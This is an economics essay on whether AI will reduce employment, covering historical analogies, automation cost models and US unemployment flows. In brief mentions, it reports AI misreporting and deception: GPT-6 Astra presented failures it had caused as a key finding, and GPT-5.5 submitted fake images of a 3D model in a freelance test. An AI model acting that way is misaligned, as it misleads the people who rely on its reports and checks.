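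The quality of the new jobs has changed too. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most new work for graduates has been in well-paid professions, while new work for people without a degree has been mainly in low-paid personal and health services. A clerk without a degree who loses their job today may well find a new kind of work, but it will often pay less.

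### Why newcomers adjusted more easily

In most of these cases total employment held up, but that did not always help the people whose jobs disappeared. A telephone operator in her thirties had spent years learning a job that no longer existed in her city, and no other large employer there had wanted her skills. A 16-year-old in the same city had lost the chance to become an operator, but had no experience to lose and could learn to type instead. Britain's wage gains likewise went mostly to the children and grandchildren of the first factory workers.

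So far AI appears to have had the opposite effect from telephone automation, since employment has fallen among the youngest workers in exposed jobs and grown among experienced ones. Part of the reason may be that a dial exchange replaced nearly all of a city's local operators at once, so the telephone company had to dismiss people. AI has taken over only parts of most jobs, and employers can adjust by hiring fewer beginners. If AI could do almost all of an occupation's work, experienced workers would lose this protection, and the operators' history suggests that they would find it hardest to recover.

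The comparison with telephone operators is more encouraging for today's beginners, provided that other employers want them. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automating the operators' work may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of young women in the most affected generations, but most of these women apparently found other work. Young people's employment at ADP's client companies has grown in jobs less exposed to AI, which could be a similar adjustment. It is too early to know whether those jobs will lead to careers as good as the ones these young people missed.

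### Why AI might not follow the pattern

Sceptics' first objection to the historical argument is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. AT&T began adopting mechanical switches in the late 1910s, but only 32% of the telephones in its network had a dial by 1930, and it did not finish the change until 1978. Generative AI reached about two-fifths of US workers in less than four years. Most of them already had a computer and an internet connection, so their employers had little to install.

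However, people can start using a tool much faster than a company can reorganise around it. AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, with a technology that dates from the 1880s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) found that AT&T could not change switching alone because it was connected to almost everything else the company did. Dial service required new telephones, new numbers, new directories and often a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar obstacles to slow AI. AI use has spread quickly among workers, but it still takes up only about 5% of working hours.

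Oks agrees that such obstacles will slow the effect on jobs, but he expects firms to overcome them faster than they did with electricity, because an AI system can think and act for itself. AI may therefore be able to help firms reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do. New firms, such as app-only banks, can also avoid the problem because they have no old organisation to change. Past delays therefore give good reason to doubt that most office jobs will disappear within two or three years, though they are only weak evidence that the change will take half a century.

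AI also affects many occupations at once. Women who could no longer become telephone operators could become typists, because the dial telephone did not automate typing. Amodei warns that office workers who retrain today may find that AI has taken over work in their new occupation too. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the dial telephone affected a much smaller share of workers than AI could. Their findings for the Depression suggest that displaced workers depend on other employers being eager to hire. Many jobs in care, construction and repair remain largely unexposed to AI, but a 50-year-old accountant is unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

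The most serious objection is that AI might also do the new tasks. In the past, people got these tasks largely because each machine could do only one thing. A mechanical switch that replaced a telephone operator could not also take a doctor's notes, so she could still do that job. An AI system that can learn many kinds of work might do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. New industries could then grow without employing many people, and past job creation would be a poor guide to the future.

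One reply is that people will continue to want other people's work. Some of the new titles in the Census index, such as tattooer, hypnotherapist and sommelier, owe little to new technology. They probably became common because customers had more money or different tastes. Bessen argued in 2015 that people would still want a financial adviser's reassurance and a doctor's bedside manner, and that computer scientists did not expect computers to acquire such abilities soon. That part of his argument is less convincing now, since AI can conduct job interviews and the applicants it interviews are more likely to be hired. The argument is stronger where customers value a service because a person provides it, as they may with a therapist or a musician. Better AI would not remove that demand, but nobody knows how many jobs the demand could support or how well they would pay.

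### Horses

Pessimists point to the example of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, most of them on farms, and only about three million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the 1980s that human workers might be displaced in the same way. As with bank tellers, demand for horses rose at first. Railways increased it for decades because horses carried passengers and freight to and from the stations. Horses lost most of their work only when engines became small enough for carts and ploughs.

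Clark, the economic historian who disputes Allen's figures, has pointed out that there was always some "wage" at which it would have made sense to employ horses, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed. The same could in principle happen to people. Even if people can always do something useful, employers may not pay them enough to live on.

Horses differ from workers in other ways too. They supplied mainly muscle power and could not retrain, whereas young women who might have become telephone operators learned to type instead. The number of horses fell because their owners bred fewer of them, and nobody controls the human population in that way. People also own shares, houses and businesses, so some of the income from machines goes to them, although very unequally. They can also vote for taxes, benefits and laws that reserve certain work for humans.

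The ability to learn new work has protected people's jobs best in the past, but it is also the advantage more capable AI would be most likely to erode. People do not need to be better than machines at anything to own property or vote, but property and votes protect incomes more reliably than jobs, since voters who could no longer find work might prefer a pension to a law that kept them employed.

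## When more capable AI would reduce employment

Earlier machines left people work that customers were willing to pay for. For more capable AI to reduce the demand for labour across the economy, roughly five conditions would have to hold:

1. AI can do nearly all the tasks in a job.
2. It costs less than a worker, even after someone has checked its work.
3. Firms reorganise so that they need fewer people.
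4. Sales no longer grow fast enough to make up for the labour saved on each unit.
5. AI also does most of the new tasks that the economy creates.

A single occupation can shrink under much weaker conditions. If customers buy little more of what it produces when the price falls, employment falls as soon as AI takes over a few tasks. But employment can rise for years while AI takes over most of the job if lower prices lead customers to buy a lot more.

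### Why employment can rise before it falls

Imagine an industry in which people do all the work at first, and the labour for one unit of the product costs 1. AI can do any task it has mastered at a tenth of the cost of a person. Let s be the share of tasks that AI does. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production,

price = (1 − s) + 0.1s

Each unit then needs only 1 − s as much human labour as before. Customers buy price^(−e) times as much, where e is again the elasticity of demand, so

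employment = (1 − s) × price^(−e)

| Share of tasks AI does | Price | Employment if e = 2 | Employment if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 2.77 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls steadily as AI does more of the tasks. At an elasticity of 2, employment rises until AI does 89% of the tasks, returns to its starting level at just under 99%, and reaches zero when AI does them all. It eventually falls because the price cannot drop below the cost of the AI, even as the labour per unit approaches zero. When AI's share of the tasks rises from 90% to 99%, the labour per unit falls by nine-tenths but the price falls by only 43%. Sales would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, but they only triple.

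An economist who studied this industry when AI did half the tasks would correctly find that employment had risen by 65%, but that finding would be a poor guide to employment once AI did more of them. Rising demand for software developers today therefore does not rule out a later fall.

The example probably makes the boom in employment too large and too long. When AI does 90% of the tasks and elasticity is 2, customers buy 28 times as much as at the start, and demand for few products could grow that much. Elasticity tends to fall as people get most of what they want, as Bessen found for cotton cloth. If it were 2 until the price fell to 0.55 times its starting level and 0.5 after that, employment would peak at 1.65 times its starting level when AI did half the tasks. It would then fall to 0.93 times its starting level when AI did 80% of the tasks and 0.56 times when AI did 90%.

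### How much of a job AI can do

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. It also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

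AI does much worse at finishing a whole piece of work than at answering single questions. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, with human reviewers deciding whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and only about 4% in March 2026. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July.

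The setup had improved along with the model. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client and sent back unsatisfactory work, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Fable 5 still failed at more than four-fifths of the projects, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The research group Epoch AI tests AI models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met on average 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about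 the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, which covered six models. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

These results understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the group drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. Hong and her co-authors expect the same to happen with other tasks. If a model meets 65% of the criteria, someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, but Epoch can hand the task over once the model reliably meets all of them. A model can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on jobs, and then a small further improvement can have a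 large effect.

AI can also save a lot of labour without completing tasks on its own. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The trial was small and covered only one task, but it suggests that the newer model cut human time by about 45% while people stayed in charge.

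### The last steps that need a person

A firm often can't sell work that is nearly right. Imas gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. When one faulty step can spoil the whole product, economists call it O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The earlier example of the consultant is based on a model of O-ring production in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026).

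The consultant spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, and the quality of the overall result is the product of the four tasks' qualities. In this example, AI does each task as well as the consultant used to in ten hours, and the quality of the consultant's own work rises in proportion to the time spent on it.

| Tasks AI does | Consultant's hours on each remaining task | Value of the work |
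|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| One | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| Two | 20 | 4 |
| Three | 40 | 4 |
| All four | None left | 1 |

Once AI automates three of the four tasks, the consultant can spend the whole week on the fourth, which makes the firm's work worth four times as much as before. If AI can't do the fourth task, the firm has nothing to sell without the consultant. If AI can do it as well as the consultant once did in ten hours, the firm could manage without the consultant, but its work would be worth only a quarter as much as with the consultant. The consultant has no advantage once AI does the task as well as someone who spends the whole week on it.

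Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise under partial automation. They also argue that exposure scores overstate displacement in partially automated jobs, because the scores add up the tasks AI could do and leave out what happens to the remaining tasks. This is a good reason not to expect a job with 60% of its tasks exposed to lose 60% of its workers.

The argument depends on extra time improving the work. Suppose the last task takes ten hours and spending longer on it doesn't improve the result. The consultant can then finish four projects a week instead of one, and the firm will keep all its consultants only if clients want four times as many projects. Workers at the bottleneck will keep their jobs as a group only if customers want much better work or much more of it.

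The last few steps left to people can also disappear suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as one chain. For example, a report might have five steps that each take a person an hour. AI can do all of them except the third, and a person spends half an hour checking its work at the end of each chain. The person spends an hour on the third step and half an hour checking each of the chains before and after it, which takes two hours in all. If AI becomes able to do the third step, it can run all five as one chain with one check, and the person's time falls to half an hour.

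AI took over only one more step, but the person's time fell by three-quarters. The firm might even hand over the third step while a person is still better at it, because this removes a check. Being better than AI at one thing may therefore protect a worker less than they expect.

### What AI costs once someone has checked its work

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI) falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is quickest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price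 of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five to ten times a year, but even at that rate, a task too expensive to automate now may be cheap in two years.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. An employer's work may also need the newest models, which are expensive. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmarks, at an average cost of $26.54. That price is low for work that takes a lawyer a day but far too high for answering a question about a bill. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. In another test of office work, described by The Decoder, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for a Chinese model to more than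 $31 for Fable 5. Speed is improving, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for a computer task that took an earlier model 75, and succeeds more often.

An employer also has to pay for the attempts that fail. Let a person's work on a task cost 1, an AI attempt a, and the check c, and let q be the share of attempts that succeed. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost is a + c + (1 − q). Trying AI first therefore saves money only if

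a + c < q

The Remote Labor Index provides a rough example. Its 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each on average. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 allowance on every project, an attempt would have cost 25% of the freelancer's price (a), but only 16% of attempts would have been acceptable (q). A client who tried AI first on every project would have paid 109% of the freelancers' price, before the cost of checking. If the same performance costs a thirteenth as much a year later, an attempt will cost about $12, and most of the cost of using AI will be checking its work. Trying AI first will then save money as long as each check costs less than $85.

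A client does better than this if they can tell in advance which projects AI will get right, because they can send the others straight to a person. An employer can also give AI only the kinds of tasks it rarely fails at, as Epoch does with its charts.

Checking doesn't necessarily get easier as models improve. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 led the office test but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would catch only by combining several sources. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model could have noticed. When AI systems instead of people graded the freelance work, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold.

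People keep some of the work as long as they do the checking. If AI did everything except the checking in the industry described above, and checking took 5% of the original labour per unit of output while the total cost was still 0.1, employment at an elasticity of 0.5 would settle at about 16% of its starting level instead of zero.

### Whether firms reorganise

Cheap and reliable AI reduces employment only if managers change how they staff the work. So far, most US executives report that AI has had no effect on headcount. This is partly because AI faces the same practical obstacles that slowed electrification.

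Managers may also have personal reasons to keep their staff. Lichtenberg describes political writer Richard Hanania's list of eight reasons why a middle manager might keep employees whose reports and spreadsheets AI could produce. They include having people to boss around, sharing the blame when things go wrong, and not feeling like a bad person for cutting jobs. Hanania offers no measurements, but his list fits a labour market in which employers dismiss and hire few people.

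These motives protect current employees much better than job seekers, because managers feel little guilt about leaving a position unfilled. They are also weaker when profits are thin, the owner runs the firm, or a new company with few employees is taking the firm's customers.

### Limits set by law, the physical world and customers

Some tasks may stay with people however capable AI becomes. In the industry example, s would then stay below 1. If s stopped at 95%, employment would be 2.4 times its starting level at an elasticity of 2, but only 13% of that level at an elasticity of 0.5. Reserving a few tasks for people therefore guarantees that some jobs remain, but how many depends on demand.

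*GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that rules restricting the automation of lawyers' and judges' work could slow automation, but does not yet include them in the model. If the law requires a qualified lawyer to sign every contract, some lawyers will still have work. But if AI drafts the contracts and finds the problems, one lawyer may be able to sign in a day what ten used to prepare. A rule that a person must hear every case or teach every class protects more jobs, because it reserves the time-consuming part. Governments can also repeal such rules, and clients who want lower fees have a reason to ask them to.

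Physical work is a stronger barrier for now. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical tasks in scientific research will advance proportionally less than digital ones by the end of the decade. AI might design a hundred new materials in an afternoon, but someone still has to make and test them. Someone also still has to wire houses and lift patients. The report also predicts strong incentives to get past these bottlenecks, since each one holds up more and more digital work. Office workers get little protection from this barrier because few of their tasks are physical.

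Some customers also want a person to do the work even if AI could do it equally well, as parents might when choosing a carer for a small child. Demand for such work could grow a lot if AI made everything else cheaper and people spent the savings on it. However, people who have lost their wages have less to spend on carers, so these jobs partly depend on people having other income.

### When new tasks also go to AI

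AI can shrink one occupation after another without reducing total employment, as long as the economy creates enough new work for people. In the model in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), new tasks help workers because people have a comparative advantage in them, meaning that, relative to machines, people are better suited to the new tasks than to the old ones. More capable AI could remove that advantage.

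Checking AI's output is one of the largest new tasks that AI has created. AI already does part of this checking, as when an agent played the demanding client in the freelance test, but it has not taken over the task. The inflated grades that AI gave to freelance work show that people are still much better at judging a finished product.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens to wages as AI takes over ever more complex tasks, up to the point where it can do everything people can. The result depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in machines.

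| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Automation is slow, and there is always more complex work for people | May rise indefinitely |
| Automation outpaces investment in machines | Can fall before AI can do everything |
| AI can do every task | Collapse |
| AI also automates the work that raises productivity | May rise, along with income from capital |
| Something that nobody can produce more of, such as land, limits growth | May fall further |

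Whether AI reduces employment and wages can depend on how much is invested in machines. In an economy that needs equal amounts of ten tasks, with ten workers on each, suppose machines become able to do five of the tasks. All 100 workers can then move to the other five and do twice as much of each as before. If there are enough machines to double the output of the automated tasks too, the economy produces twice as much and still needs all 100 workers. If the machines can only match the old output, 50 workers are enough for the five tasks people still do, and competition for those jobs pushes wages down.

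Computing capacity decides which case applies to AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist, but this assumes that they run on cheap models. There would be far fewer agents that can finish a freelance project. For now, this scarcity gives people some protection even where AI is better, because it is more profitable to use the best models on the most valuable work and leave the rest to people, but that protection weakens as AI costs fall.

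When AI can do every task and firms can add as much of it as they like, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost. At the AI cost in the industry example, the wage would fall to a tenth of its old level. People could still find work in principle, as Clark said of horses, but many would not accept it at that wage, and minimum wage laws would make much of it illegal. The wage collapse in the model could then appear in practice as a fall in employment.

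Average pay might not show that jobs were disappearing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, in which total labour income and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate. If only two in every hundred jobs remained and paid as well as before, labour income would fall by 98% but the average wage would not change.

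## How displacement becomes unemployment

If AI displaces millions of workers, the effect on unemployment depends on how quickly they lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. If 100,000 people lose their jobs every month and each finds another after two months, about 200,000 of them are out of work at any time. If each takes a year instead, the number rises to about 1.2 million.

### Unemployment at current rates

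As in the comparison of exposed and less exposed workers, s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the job-finding rate. Unemployment settles where as many people enter it as leave it, at

u = s / (s + f)

Unemployment depends on how quickly people enter it and how quickly they leave it. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, compare it to the water level in a bathtub, which depends on both the tap and the drain. Unemployment rates calculated from these two flows have had a correlation of 0.98 with the official rate since 2018, according to the Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026).

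In September 2026, 1.86 million unemployed people found work, about 26% of the roughly seven million who were unemployed in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. FRED's *Labor Force Flows Employed to Unemployed (LNS17400000)* (2026) shows that 1.45 million people went from a job to unemployment in September and 1.56 million in October, or between 0.9% and 1% of employed people each month. These counts leave out people who enter unemployment from outside the labour force, such as graduates looking for a first job. The examples below, which are illustrations rather than forecasts, therefore use a slightly higher 1.1% for s, and 26% for f, which together give an unemployment rate close to the actual one.

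Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers. If 9% were displaced evenly over ten years, the monthly separation rate, s, would rise by 0.075 percentage points. Over two years, it would rise by 0.375 points.

| Case | s | f | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 1.1% | 26% | 4.1% |
| AI displaces 9% over ten years | 1.175% | 26% | 4.3% |
| AI displaces 9% over two years | 1.475% | 26% | 5.4% |
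| The same, and job finding slows | 1.475% | 20% | 6.9% |
| Only job finding slows | 1.1% | 20% | 5.2% |

Displacing 9% of workers over ten years would affect about 120,000 people a month, while employers already lay off 1.6 million in an ordinary month. In the last row, no additional workers lose their jobs, but unemployment still rises by more than a percentage point. If the job-finding rate fell by half, to 13%, while AI displaced 9% of workers over two years, unemployment would reach 10.2%, near the bottom of Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20%.

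The gap between unemployment and these levels shrinks by about a quarter each month, so most of the rise comes within half a year. Unemployment also falls back within months after displacement ends, if displaced workers find jobs as fast as other unemployed people.

Early evidence suggests that people who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations have more trouble finding new ones. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the bank's study of people who have lost such jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The second figure looks less certain because it comes from a government survey in January 2026, when less than a year had passed since most of the 2025 job losses. Some of these people may also have lost their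 jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) estimates that displacing 6% to 7% of workers over ten years would raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. The formula gives only 0.2 points, and would give 0.6 if displaced workers took about 11 months on average to find a job, instead of the four months that an f of 26% implies. Goldman used a different method, so it may not expect searches that long, but the comparison shows how much the rise in unemployment depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

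### Few layoffs and few hires

In September 2026, US employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce and laid off 1%, Lichtenberg reports. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) gives the same rates for October. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. The hiring rate is much lower than f because it is a share of all jobs, not of unemployed people.

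New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, when the labour force was less than half as large. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) quotes an economist who distrusts figures from around Thanksgiving, but the four-week average was also very low, at 194,000. The Chicago Fed notes claims may undercount job losses, because white-collar workers with severance pay may not qualify for benefits or bother to apply.

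The Chicago Fed attributes almost 80% of the rise in unemployment between January 2023 and February 2026 to people finding jobs more slowly. Kaymak also found this slowdown in occupations exposed to AI. Unemployment has fallen to 4.0% since February 2026.

In November, the typical unemployed person had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years. This common measure is misleading at the moment, because it has risen even though fewer people are unemployed. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that fewer people are now in the early weeks of a search, while the number who have been looking for 15 weeks or more has hardly changed.

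There are also some signs of stronger demand for office workers. In October, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The overall hiring rate did not rise, but if AI's effect were growing, openings in these industries should have fallen.

If hiring slows again, any new wave of layoffs will raise unemployment more. In the table, displacing 9% of workers over two years adds 1.3 percentage points to unemployment when f is 26%, and almost 1.7 points when f is 20%.

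### Why Goldman Sachs expects the effect to come in a recession

Goldman gets its 9% by assuming that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. The Chinese journalist 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, explains the rest of the calculation. In the past, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology led an extra 0.5% to 0.6% of workers to lose or leave their jobs and reduced hiring by about 0.2% of employment. Multiplying these figures by 15 gives up to 9% of workers displaced, plus a loss of 3% of employment through slower hiring.

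The same 1% raised unemployment by at most 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect faded after about two years. If the whole 15% came at once and the relationship still held, unemployment would rise by up to six percentage points. If the 15% were spread over ten years, most of each year's effect would fade before the effects of the next few years arrived.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman has raised its estimate without changing its productivity assumption. In August 2025, the bank expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers, within a range of 3% to 14%. According to the Miami Herald, the new method counts everyone whom automation pushes out of a job, including those who do not become unemployed.

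So far Goldman sees only a small effect. Its economist Joseph Briggs said that AI was reducing monthly payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs. By October, the bank thought that hiring for AI-related construction had largely made up for the loss in the most exposed industries.

Briggs expects displacement to speed up when the economy weakens. He found that a 1% productivity gain raised unemployment by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when national unemployment was already rising. He also studied 25 occupations, including photo processors, proofreaders and travel agents. Their employment fell by an average of 25% over five years, and by another 4% for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. He picked these occupations because technology had reduced the need for them, so the 25% is close to a worst case.

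In 19 of the 25 occupations, the share of workers who left or lost their jobs each year went up, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Among young workers in AI-exposed jobs, by contrast, hiring has fallen but the share who leave or lose their jobs has not risen. Employers may not have started dismissing people yet, or something other than AI may explain much of the fall in hiring.

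Firms have reasons to wait for a recession before reorganising and cutting jobs. Reorganising an office disrupts its work, and a firm loses less business from the disruption when it has few orders. Managers who did not want to dismiss anyone also have a better excuse for doing so when sales are falling.

A slow transition could therefore cause a sudden rise in unemployment. Suppose AI displaces 9% of workers over ten years, but half of them lose their jobs in a single recession year. The monthly displacement rate in that year would be 0.375%, the same as in the two-year case. With f at 20%, unemployment would reach 6.9%, not counting the recession's ordinary layoffs.

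This is a bank's forecast, and Goldman has already misjudged unemployment this year. In March it expected the rate to edge up to 4.5% in 2026, but by November the rate had fallen to 4.0%.

### Routine jobs in past recessions

The academic case for this argument comes mainly from Jaimovich and Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). They studied routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, whose share of US employment had been shrinking for 35 years. Essentially all of the job losses in these occupations happened in downturns. The jobs did not come back afterwards, so total employment recovered slowly even when output had recovered. In Briggs's more recent data, the share of Americans in routine jobs also dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and stayed roughly level in between.

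Steps like these can appear even if firms automate at a constant pace. Suppose automation removes 1% of clerical jobs every year. In each of eight good years, general growth adds 1% to clerical employment, and in the ninth year a recession removes 8%. Clerical employment then stays level for eight years and drops by 9% in the ninth. Many routine jobs are also in manufacturing and construction, which shed workers in most recessions regardless of technology. In 2020, jobs were lost because a pandemic closed workplaces.

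Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the second half of the argument in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), using 71 recessions in 17 developed countries. If automation caused slow recoveries in employment, other countries that automated routine work should have had them too. They found that employment had not recovered more slowly after recent recessions, even in industries with many routine tasks. This casts doubt on technology as the cause of jobless recoveries outside the United States, but it is weaker evidence on whether firms time layoffs to coincide with recessions.

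It is well established that US routine jobs disappeared mainly in recessions, but much less certain that recessions made firms automate faster. Briggs tested this more directly by comparing productivity gains in good and bad times, and the extra effect he found was moderate. The next recession may not follow the old pattern, because Jaimovich and Siu found jobless recoveries only in middle-skill work, while AI also affects many professional jobs.

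### What could soften or worsen the rise

Displaced workers find jobs faster if their skills fit the work on offer. Goldman found that among people who lost jobs to earlier technologies, those who were young, college-educated or living in cities lost about half as much pay as the rest over the next ten years. People who had spent less time in their old job also did better, probably because their skills were less specialised.

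But many of the growing jobs are a poor match for office workers. Goldman Sachs mentions low-paid work such as cleaning and home care, and skilled technical work such as wiring. The bank expects growing demand for power to create roughly 500,000 jobs by 2030, enough for about 3% of the 15 million people AI might displace. Some of those jobs will also be far from the offices that cut staff, and a homeowner whose partner has a good job may not want to move.

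Other people will stop looking for work. If a third of the people displaced in the two-year case left the labour force immediately, unemployment would be about 4.9% instead of 5.4%, but almost five million people would have dropped out. Older workers are the most likely to leave. Among people who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 2023 and 2025, 73% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64 and 39% of those aged 65 or over.

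People who lose jobs to technology do worse than other displaced workers, especially in a recession. Goldman estimates that a recession widens the gap by about three weeks of unemployment and five percentage points in the risk of leaving the labour force (reported in Fortune, 2026).

There is little sign so far of a mass exit from the labour force. Published figures show the US labour force shrinking by a million in the year to November 2026, but Berger points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising earlier months. With consistent population estimates, the labour force grew by 337,000. That is still much slower growth than the year before, but it weakens the claim that unemployment is low because people have given up looking for work.

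Goldman thinks early job losses from AI might lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Lower rates encourage spending, which normally leads firms to hire and so raises f. Rate cuts would help less if firms met the extra demand with AI. The Fed also has less freedom to cut while prices are rising by 3.7% a year. Berger thinks tighter monetary policy could slow or reverse the labour market's recovery during 2027.

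Unemployment benefits let people keep spending after they lose their wages, which protects jobs at the businesses they buy from. Benefits may also lead some people to search longer, which raises unemployment slightly but can result in a better job. In most states, regular benefits last at most 26 weeks. In November, 28% of unemployed people had been looking for at least 27 weeks, so many of them have probably used up any benefits they had. Congress has usually extended benefits in recessions, but it might not if AI displaced people gradually while the economy was growing.
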